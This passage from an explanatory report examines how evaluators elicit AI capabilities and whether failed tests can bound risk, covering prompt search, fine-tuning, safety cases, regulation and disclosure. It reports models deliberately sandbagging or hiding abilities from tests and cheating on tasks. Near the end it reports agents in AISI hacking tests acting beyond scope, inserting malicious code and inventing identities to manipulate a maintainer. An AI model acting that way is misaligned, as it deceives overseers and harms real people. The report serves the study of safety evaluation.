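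Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why fine-tuning may work better in their experiments than it would elsewhere. They had trained the strong model for each task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to bring out than a skill learned naturally. They also added the lock to an already finished model. In a small artificial task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. They still needed few examples, but they were tiny networks applying simple functions to four numbers.

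The results for prompting are harder to interpret because they depend on how well the researchers built the lock. A prompt that fails against circuit-breaking might still work on a model that only needs clearer instructions. Researchers also can't use locked models to measure how much a tool or a larger token budget would add, though these account for some of the largest gains in hacking tests.

An elicitation method that can't recover a skill the model is known to have is clearly too weak, but recovering one is a fairly easy test. METR suggests running a whole evaluation on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't affect the final score, but doesn't require this.

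### Can automatic search replace prompt lore?

Writing prompts by hand takes few resources, and a person who has just read the failed runs can respond to what went wrong. But two people will write different prompts, and neither can know how many better ones they missed. An automatic search at least follows a procedure that others can repeat.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared such searches with the fixed prompt of HELM, a widely used testing framework, on six models and seven benchmarks in science, mathematics and medicine. One search ran the model on training questions, kept correct answers as possible worked examples, and tried 16 combinations of up to three examples on separate validation questions. The other also had a language model propose new instructions, and used earlier results to decide what to try next. Neither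 search had access to the test questions.

| Prompt | Average of six models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 60.5% | 64.8% | 70.9% | 47.8% |
| Same instruction in a structured layout | 61.4% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 49.3% |
| Structured layout with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 69.4% | 72.7% | 59.0% |
| Search for worked examples | 66.5% | 69.3% | 73.1% | 60.3% |
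| Search for instructions and examples | 66.2% | 69.8% | 73.1% | 60.4% |

The best prompt for each model beat the fixed one by about six points on average. Almost all of that gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the searches added next to nothing. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained nothing from the request. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 13 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the fixed prompt, but a point lower with a prompt that asked for reasoning. Most current models reason without being asked, so they would probably gain less.

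A prompt search can also lower scores. On one exam, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with the fixed prompt and 68.5% with step-by-step reasoning, but only 56.5% with the prompt from the more elaborate search. That search had just 35 questions for training and 35 for validation. Luck alone typically moves a score on 35 questions by about eight points, so the search could easily have picked a poor prompt.

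This is a serious obstacle for dangerous capability evaluations, which rarely have tasks to spare. Trying 16 combinations on 100 validation questions takes 1,600 answers. Exam answers are cheap, but at the roughly $10 that AISI paid for an average hacking run with a 50-million-token limit, the same search would cost about $16,000 per model. It would also use up 100 hacking challenges before the test began, and Cybench has only 40. A tester could search with smaller token budgets, but the prompt that did best might not be the best one for long runs.

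### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning has worked best for drawing out hidden skills, but an outside evaluator needs correct demonstrations and either the model's weights or a training service from the developer. Few people can write demonstrations of a dangerous task, and the demonstrations may themselves be hazardous. Human examples may also teach the wrong approach. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* cites a test of AI research skills in which agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that learned to copy the humans might do worse.

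A higher score after fine-tuning may also mean that the model has learned something new. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn a simple harmful behaviour through direct training. Keeping the training and test tasks separate stops the model from memorising answers, but the model can still learn the general skill. Training on tasks less similar to the test teaches the model less about the test, but it may fail to bring out a skill the model already has. This happened when Taylor and colleagues trained their models on different tasks.

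Accuracy can't settle the matter, since a model with a hidden skill and a model without it may start with the same score and finish with the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way. Just before the model trains on each example, the tester records how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. The tester then subtracts the average error of the finished model on new examples, and adds up the differences:

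EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the error on the first example, L is the finished model's average error, and EDL stands for excess description length.

On a quiz with four options per question, a model that has no idea of the answer makes an error of 2 bits per question. Suppose two models start there and both finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 0.1 after a single example, so its total excess over that final error is 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its excess averages 0.95 bits and totals about 950. The first model probably had the skill already and only needed to be shown what to do, while the second had to learn it.

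*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the millions or billions in a model, closed up to half of the gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

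A small total doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, because a very simple skill also takes little information to teach. Part of the early improvement can come from learning the answer format. The measure should be more informative for complex abilities such as writing a working exploit, which a model is unlikely to learn from one example.

For some threats, whether fine-tuning created a skill or drew out one the model already had matters less than how much training it took. If a developer releases a model's weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model and obtain a skill that appears after ten examples, whether or not the model already had it. If attackers can only send prompts, they may be unable to use a skill that the tester's training created, and the fine-tuned score may overstate the danger. But if the model already had the skill, someone may eventually find a prompt that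 brings it out.

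## Can a failed test set an upper bound on capability?

A model's failure on a test can't show the most it could do in any set-up. It can help support the narrower claim that attackers with a certain level of skill, access and money wouldn't get the model to do something dangerous before the next test. This requires testers to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, and the developer to keep the model's weights secure.

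### The argument against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their argument has four steps:

1. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task in one set-up.
2. A better set-up can turn failures into successes without any change to the model. Their main example is Project Naptime, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one hacking test from 5% to 100%.
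3. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best set-up.
4. A failure is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

After Naptime, it is hard to dispute that a test's set-up can hide an ability. Testers also can't tell when they have found the best set-up. Even if scores stop rising with more tokens, or a set-up recovers a hidden skill, another that nobody has tried might work better.

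The strength of the evidence from a failed test depends on how good the testing was. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have a skill as to lack it, and the tests would reveal the skill 90% of the time if it were there. After a failure, the probability that the model has the skill drops from 50% to about 9%. If the tests would reveal it only half the time, the probability drops to 33%. Careful testing can therefore provide strong evidence of inability, but only if the testers know roughly how often their tests would reveal such a skill. Hidden-skill experiments provide this rate only for skills that researchers deliberately hid.

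Barnett and Thiergart also point out that models can learn during a task. An agent might narrowly fail a separate test of each step in an attack, yet complete the whole attack by learning what it lacks from manuals and error messages.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about models that hide their abilities. A model that hides an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so anyone who argues from behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. Barnett and Thiergart's argument applies even to a cooperative model, because the testers may not have found the right set-up.

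Barnett and Thiergart think that more thorough testing can't remove this limit as long as evaluations rely on observed behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is less pessimistic about the future, but agrees that current tests are "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability.

### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its claim can be very broad. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No number of failed tests could support that claim, because someone could always retrain the model.

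Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out a more limited argument about hacking. A developer who follows their template would do the following:

1. Describe a specific attack by naming the attacker, the method and the target. In the main example, a technical person with no hacking expertise looks for exploitable flaws in critical national infrastructure.
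2. Choose capture-the-flag challenges that require similar skills.
3. Measure how well people at different skill levels do on these challenges without the model. The model must not raise the non-expert to the next level, which the template calls a "cybersecurity apprentice".
4. Test the model in several ways, for example as an agent working alone and as an assistant to a person.
5. Argue that the testers drew out enough of the model's ability and that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

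The developer tests the easiest attacks first because it assumes that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is plausible for people, but a task that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

The challenges also have to resemble the real attack. In a parallel from biology, *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) distinguishes finding errors planted in a laboratory protocol from helping a user work out why an experiment failed. A model might fail at one and succeed at the other.

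The template's answer to Barnett and Thiergart is that the amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker, but for a sophisticated one testers need a thorough search like the one METR recommends. In either case, testers only have to find a set-up at least as good as the attacker could build, not the best possible one.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for human misuse, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that evaluations were overlooking important kinds of attack or failing to draw out models' abilities. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge similar weaknesses, noting that some attackers keep their improvements secret and that a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on. For entirely new kinds of attack, their template relies on monitoring after release and on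 the developer's ability to take the model offline quickly.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to assign probabilities to a seven-component fragment of this argument. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be about 48%. The calculation assumes the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion could provide more confidence, but Barrett and colleagues expect the full safety case to be harder to support than the fragment.

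### Bounds relative to an attacker

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe two ways to satisfy "sufficient elicitation". Testers can bring the model close to the ceiling of its ability, or they can use past improvements in elicitation to estimate how far their results fall below it. The team, led by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that the science of elicitation is young and that rules for what counts as sufficient are hard to set because methods change quickly.

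Redwood Research avoids having to find the ceiling by using a team of testers to stand in for the attackers. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely attackers combined, and they are probably more skilled. If they can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. Redwood Research calls this "human-bounding" elicitation, and whether it works depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'.

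That comparison is easier to make than a claim about every possible set-up, but effort doesn't reliably predict results. In Palisade's hacking competitions, 17 hours of work on a scaffold once achieved as much as 500 hours, and an outside team later did far better than the organisers. Everyone on a large team can overlook something that a single outsider notices.

The defensible claim would be roughly that, until the next test, nobody with a given level of skill, kind of access and budget will get the model to do a given task more often than a stated rate. The table shows what testers would have to match for different attackers.

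| Attacker | What the testers must match | Main weakness of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Novice using a public service | Ordinary prompting and ready-made scaffolds | Novices can copy an expert's set-up once it is public |
| Well-funded criminal group | The best known scaffolds, large token budgets and many attempts | The group may have private tools and data |
| State agency | Unknown | Its skills are secret, and it may be able to steal the weights |
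| Anyone with released weights | All later research on improving the model | The developer can't withdraw the model |

Testers can have advantages over attackers. They may have a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune, while an attacker can only send prompts to a public service that refuses many requests. If the testers fail under these easier conditions, their failure is stronger evidence that the attacker would fail too.

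A state agency is the hardest attacker to represent. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that it may have little reason to put effort into a model no better than its own experts. That changes if the model exceeds human ability, or if a weaker model makes attacks possible on a scale people couldn't manage.

### Released weights and later improvements

Once a developer releases a model's weights, attackers have essentially the same access as the testers and can remove refusals, fine-tune the model and run it without monitoring. A failed test would then set an upper bound only if the testers could get as much out of the model as anyone who might ever work on it, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The same problem arises if someone steals the weights, so a claim that relies on testers having better access than attackers also relies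 on the developer keeping the weights secure.

New methods can invalidate the claim even if the weights stay secure. Someone may publish a better scaffold, or falling prices may let an attacker buy more tokens with the same money. Redwood Research proposes treating each test as valid for a limited period and repeating it as methods improve. Testers can read the same publications as attackers, and if a new test shows a dangerous jump in capability, the developer can restrict the model, though it can do little once the weights have been released.

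### A model acting on its own

If the worry is that a model will pursue harmful goals without human direction, comparing testers with human attackers doesn't help. The model might use abilities that no tester brought out, and it might underperform in tests to conceal them.

Redwood Research has examined when prompting a helpful-only model would be enough to bound the risk. A model's developer would first list the reasons it might underperform, such as reluctance to cause harm, a habit of imitating human limitations, and deliberate sandbagging. Training the model to be helpful-only should remove any of these behaviours that appear often during that training. Reluctance to cause harm would probably disappear if the training included a few dangerous tasks. A model that sandbagged only on the most important safety tests might never do so during training, so the training wouldn't remove the behaviour.

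Prompting is therefore enough only if the developer can argue that such selective sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can think of the strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while solving hard ones. When it published the analysis, it thought models weren't yet capable of selective sandbagging. Developers would have to recheck this for newer models, which are better at telling tests from ordinary use.

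If sandbagging is possible, fine-tuning on correct examples is the main alternative, but human examples may teach the model an approach that suits it poorly. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can provide examples of an attack that only the model has discovered.

Google DeepMind published an inability argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm covertly, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and found it unusually explicit. But DeepMind hadn't specified whether the claim covered only the model or also scaffolds, memory and tools, so it wasn't clear which set-ups the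 upper bound covered.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If a model could cause harm through a similar mistake or a single approved change, even a correct upper bound on its stealth wouldn't show that it was safe. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make deployment decisions or had written it only as research.

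### What does it mean to have a capability?

An upper bound is a claim about what a model can't do, so it depends on what "can" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, which adapts an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Their full definition requires this to hold under at least one set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for the output is that the model was aiming at that task, and this doesn't require the model to have intentions.

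On this account, a capability that appears with only one strange prompt is still a capability. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, because one working set-up establishes an ability, while inability means that no such set-up exists. Under Harding and Sharadin's test procedure, testers conclude that a model lacks an ability if no set-up works, but they can try only some set-ups, so that conclusion is always provisional.

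Their definition excludes some correct answers. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model hasn't shown that it can add. A tester can check for this by changing the numbers, which should change the answer, and by rewording the question, which shouldn't. Similarly, an exploit that an agent worked out should change if the software flaw changes, but not if someone rewrites the comments in the code.

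This check is hard to apply when irrelevant wording changes a model's answers, as "Please" did for GPT-4o on some science questions. The tester can treat the wording as a background condition, hold it fixed, and vary something else, but then the line between the task and its background is partly the tester's choice.

"Reliably" is also open to interpretation. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates a model's ceiling, the share of tasks it solves on at least one attempt, from its floor, the share it solves on every attempt. If a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks and solves nine of them at least once but none every time, its ceiling is 90% and its floor is zero. A business that relies on the model cares about the floor, but the ceiling matters more for an attacker who can retry.

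*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classes a model as incapable of solving a problem if its success probability is below about 2.3%. That cut-off may be sensible for studying mathematical reasoning, but a hacker with a 2.3% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. A perfect content filter would remove an ability from the service that people use but leave the model's general ability intact. The same distinction applies to claims about a particular attacker. Someone who uses a public service can change the prompt and scaffold but not the weights or the filter, so a claim about that person has to cover fewer set-ups than a claim about an attacker who has the weights and can change nearly everything.

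### What 60 failures show

Suppose a tester runs one hacking task 60 times with the same set-up, and the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the tester can put the success rate below 4.9% with 95% confidence.

At the 4.9% limit, an attacker with 20 attempts would still succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The limit also assumes that the 60 runs are independent. If a required file is missing, all of them fail for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one run.

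The result's main limitation is that it applies only to the set-up tested. To learn about others, the tester has to sample set-ups as well as runs. Suppose the tester draws five at random from a complete list of the set-ups an attacker might use, tests each thoroughly enough to know whether it works, and finds that none does. The same formula, with 5 in place of 60, gives an upper limit of about 45%, so nearly half of the set-ups on the list could still work.

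| Failures in a row | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The table applies to repeated runs of one set-up, where the rate is how often that set-up succeeds, and to random draws from the list, where the rate is the share of set-ups that work.

A tester limited to 60 runs might give 12 to each of five set-ups. But a set-up that succeeds 5% of the time has a 54% chance of failing all 12 runs. If every working set-up were this unreliable, up to 98% of the set-ups on the list could work, and it still wouldn't be surprising for all five tested to fail.

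Alternatively, the tester could draw a new set-up for each of the 60 runs. If all of them fail, the average success rate across the list is below 4.9%, again with 95% confidence. Even then, almost one set-up in 20 could work every time.

Safety engineers have a similar problem with systems whose reliability depends on the weather or lighting. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant machine learning, divides operating conditions into situations, such as rain with strong wind, and gives a separate guarantee for each. It assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, but not across them. Giving each set-up its own guarantee would be expensive. Five prompts, four scaffolds and three token budgets make 60 combinations, and 60 runs of each make 3,600 runs for a single task. At $10 per run, about what AISI paid for long hacking runs, that would cost $36,000.

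### Why real set-ups are not random draws

Nobody has a complete list of the set-ups an attacker might use, so testers can't sample from one at random. They choose set-ups they know, often built from shared code. Five versions of the same ReAct loop may all lack the same tool, in which case their failures are closer to one independent sample than to five.

Attackers can keep searching until they find a set-up that works, rather than drawing one at random. Even if only 1% of set-ups work, an attacker who tries 100 random ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The attacker can then share it, and others can copy it without repeating the search. The share of set-ups that work therefore matters less than whether any attacker is likely to find one.

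Testers also search deliberately. A tester who reads the logs, fixes each fault and still gets no success has better evidence than someone who tried the same number of random prompts. But no standard formula converts that extra care into a percentage.

Testers can therefore state a statistical limit only for the set-up they used. The claim that attackers won't find a much better set-up needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of the testers' skills and budgets with those of likely attackers, or the results of an outside team.

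### Adding a safety margin

A developer can allow for ability that a test missed by acting before the measured score reaches the level it considers dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting such conservative thresholds to protect against attackers who have better data or undisclosed methods. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability then holds only if the measured score plus a margin stays below the dangerous level.

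Suppose cybersecurity apprentices solve 60% of a set of challenges, and the developer treats that score as dangerous. A non-expert using the model solves 20%. Adding a margin of 30 points gives an adjusted score of 50%, which is below the threshold, so the developer can claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the next model raises the measured score to 35%, the adjusted score is 65%, and the developer can no longer make that claim, even though the measured score is still far below 60%.

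The margin has to cover sampling error, better set-ups that already exist, and improvements that people will make before the next test. To help set its size, researchers could make the historical estimate that Balesni and colleagues suggest. For each of many past evaluations, they would compare the score that the original testers reported with the best score anyone obtained from the same model over the following year, to see how large such gains usually are.

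If the next case is comparable to the past ones, its gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With *n* past gains, the chance that the next exceeds the largest of them is 1/(*n* + 1). A developer who uses the largest of ten past gains as the margin therefore has about a 9% chance of setting it too low. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 19 comparable cases, and to 1% requires 99.

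Comparable cases would be hard to find. METR gained 8 points by working on its GPT-4 scaffold, while Naptime raised a score from a test without tools by as much as 95 points. A margin of 8 points would have been far too small for the Naptime test, and a margin of 95 would rule out almost every model. The past cases should come from testers who had worked about as hard as the current testers. Researchers would also have to include attempts that failed to improve the score, because people are more likely to publish large gains.

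Percentage points may also be the wrong unit, since a score can't rise above 100% and the same gain can mean different things on different tests. For hacking, a developer could express the margin in task length. AISI's larger token budget raised the best models' estimated time horizon about sevenfold, so a test with the smaller budget would have needed a margin of about sevenfold to account for the difference in budget alone.

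Many developers test for early warning signs instead of the dangerous ability itself, and a margin on such a test may not help. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear at once. A developer who responded as soon as the warning score rose could then still be too late.

The developer can at least check the margin afterwards. If someone later gets a score from the same model that exceeds the original score plus the margin, the margin was too small. DeepMind's outside reviewers recommend that a safety case explain which observed behaviour would invalidate it, and such a score would be a clear example.

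## What do developers, evaluators and regulators require?

The leading AI developers have published policies for testing their models and limiting risks, but most of their commitments are too vague for an outsider to check. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to these policies. Some outside evaluators describe their set-ups in detail, but most academic papers on reasoning models don't report whether reasoning was on. Since the summer of 2026, testers have restricted agents' access to the internet, which makes hacking tests safer but less like a real attack.

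### What the safety frameworks promise

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

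A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The table gives this "peer ceiling" for each part of the assessment.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Capability tests matter most for risk analysis and evaluation, the area with the lowest top score. In this area, Stelling and colleagues look for paired thresholds, which require a model that reaches a certain level of risk to have safeguards of matching effectiveness. They also look for a risk tolerance, which is the most harm a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining this tolerance. Thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

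A vague threshold undermines an inability argument even when the testing is good. A tester can check whether a score of 20% plus a margin of 30 points stays below a threshold of 60%, but can't do this if the threshold is defined only as "severe".

According to the assessment, thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Companies may also need to update their safeguards when outsiders develop better scaffolds, even if the model hasn't changed. A framework that requires new tests only for new models would miss these improvements in scaffolding.

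Most of the companies avoid firm commitments on major decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Similar wording about elicitation would commit a company to very little, because "appropriate" elicitation could cover both Meta's original prompt and Naptime, which led to very different scores for the same model. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, so nothing in their frameworks indicates that an auditor would check whether the testers had tried hard enough.

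These scores cover much more than testing, so Anthropic's 34% does not measure its elicitation specifically. They also reflect what companies promised in writing in 2025, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than it promised. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. The Code also says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access to models, but doesn't explain what that means in practice. The type of access determines which elicitation methods an evaluator can use. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't fine-tune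 the model, and in experiments, fine-tuning was the most reliable way to recover hidden skills.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine may give companies a reason to promise less. For example, stopping at 10 million tokens per hacking run would violate a commitment to use 50 million, but it would be hard to show that it violated a commitment to "sufficient" effort.

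Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help developers establish good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, and that it is not trying to mandate requirements. The United States has also chosen a voluntary approach to hacking tests, and WDEZ reports that the Trump administration has finalised the details.

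### What outside evaluators disclose

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in late 2025, shows how much an evaluator can disclose. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or survive on their own by acquiring resources and evading shutdown. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide uncertainty range of 75 minutes to almost six hours.

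METR also reported how the estimate changed under other assumptions.

| Set-up or way of counting | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold (preliminary) | Under 1 h |

A tester who had used only Codex would have reported less than 40% of the main estimate. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't run Codex on exactly the same tasks. Still, the gap is surprising because the model is sold for use in Codex. METR suspects that OpenAI designed the scaffold for a different kind of work.

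METR set a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest up to then, partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. The model's score rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped much in this set-up.

METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Removing only tasks that the model failed can only raise the estimate, a bias METR acknowledges. When METR removed the same tasks for GPT-5, its time horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faults affected both models' estimates but not the comparison between them.

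The report then goes further than most by giving a rough upper bound on what OpenAI's models might reach within six months. METR calculated it in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's current time horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving.
2. It extended each of these trends forward. To be cautious, it assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model some time before the release.
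3. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

This is about five times the measured time horizon. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for either of the dangers it was studying. The gap between the measurement and the bound serves as a safety margin, but METR based it on past progress between models, not on past elicitation gaps. The margin covers future models only if no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power breaks the trend. It also assumes that METR's scaffold wasn't far below the best one available.

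For that last assumption, METR relied partly on OpenAI. The company assured METR that it had shared any technique it knew of that drastically improved performance, and that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not verify these statements. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. Readers may reasonably trust the conclusion less for these reasons, which they know only because METR disclosed them.

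Developers have been less open in some of their own reports. OpenAI left important parts of the set-up unspecified when it reported hacking scores based on twelve tries, as did Google DeepMind in its inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Outside evaluators often have very little time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, in which the company runs thousands of simulations or more on several models. METR's elicitation guidelines recommend reading failed runs, repairing the set-up and trying again, but such a schedule leaves little time for this. A report should therefore state how long the testers had, because a lack of success after three days is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than the same result after three months.

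Disclosure also matters when a model succeeds. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The result therefore shows that the model can break into this simulated network under those conditions, but not that it could break into a real company's network.

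### How academic papers describe their tests

Doctors, lawyers and officials often learn what AI can do from academic papers. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how well such papers describe what they tested. They searched a database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the tested models with the best publicly available model at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall scale of model ability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

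The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of this gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the researchers ran their tests. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers careful enough to record the date also tend to test newer models.

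The papers also described their set-ups poorly. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell which setting produced a score. On the law school test, turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score by more than three points, while the choice of prompt had little effect.

In an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Someone might test a small model without reasoning, tools or web search and report that language models fail at diagnosis. The result may be correct for that model and set-up, but a news story would probably leave both out.

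Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses from a poor set-up could accumulate. If nine choices each keep 95% of a model's performance, 63% remains (0.95⁹). If each keeps 90%, only 39% remains. This assumes the losses are independent. In practice, a good choice can make up for a bad one. For example, Palisade's best InterCode agent lost only a few tasks when the team removed any one of its features.

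The audit didn't repeat any experiments with better models, so it doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. A newer model with tools might fail at the same tasks. Papers on diagnosis or education also don't measure dangerous capabilities, but the same problem applies to research that does. A paper reporting that "AI" can't help with a laboratory technique may reassure officials even if the researchers tested only one outdated chatbot.

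The audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It recommends that journal editors and reviewers enforce the checklist and that funders make such disclosure a condition of grants. Funders would also provide access to models, because some researchers may be unable to get or afford the best ones.

### Testing hackers without the internet

AISI used to give agents open internet access in its hacking tests and switch off the developers' filters, so it could measure the most a model could do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert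 malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

Faults in the set-up contributed to this behaviour. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond its intended scope as the only way to solve the task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). However, in some runs the agent behaved this way even with all the instructions it needed.

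Irregular had a similar problem when it invented a company name for a simulated target without realising that the name matched a real web domain. It had also unintentionally left internet access on, and several models attacked the real site. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. By then it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs its tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to WDEZ, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will assess outside evaluators' requests for internet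 access.

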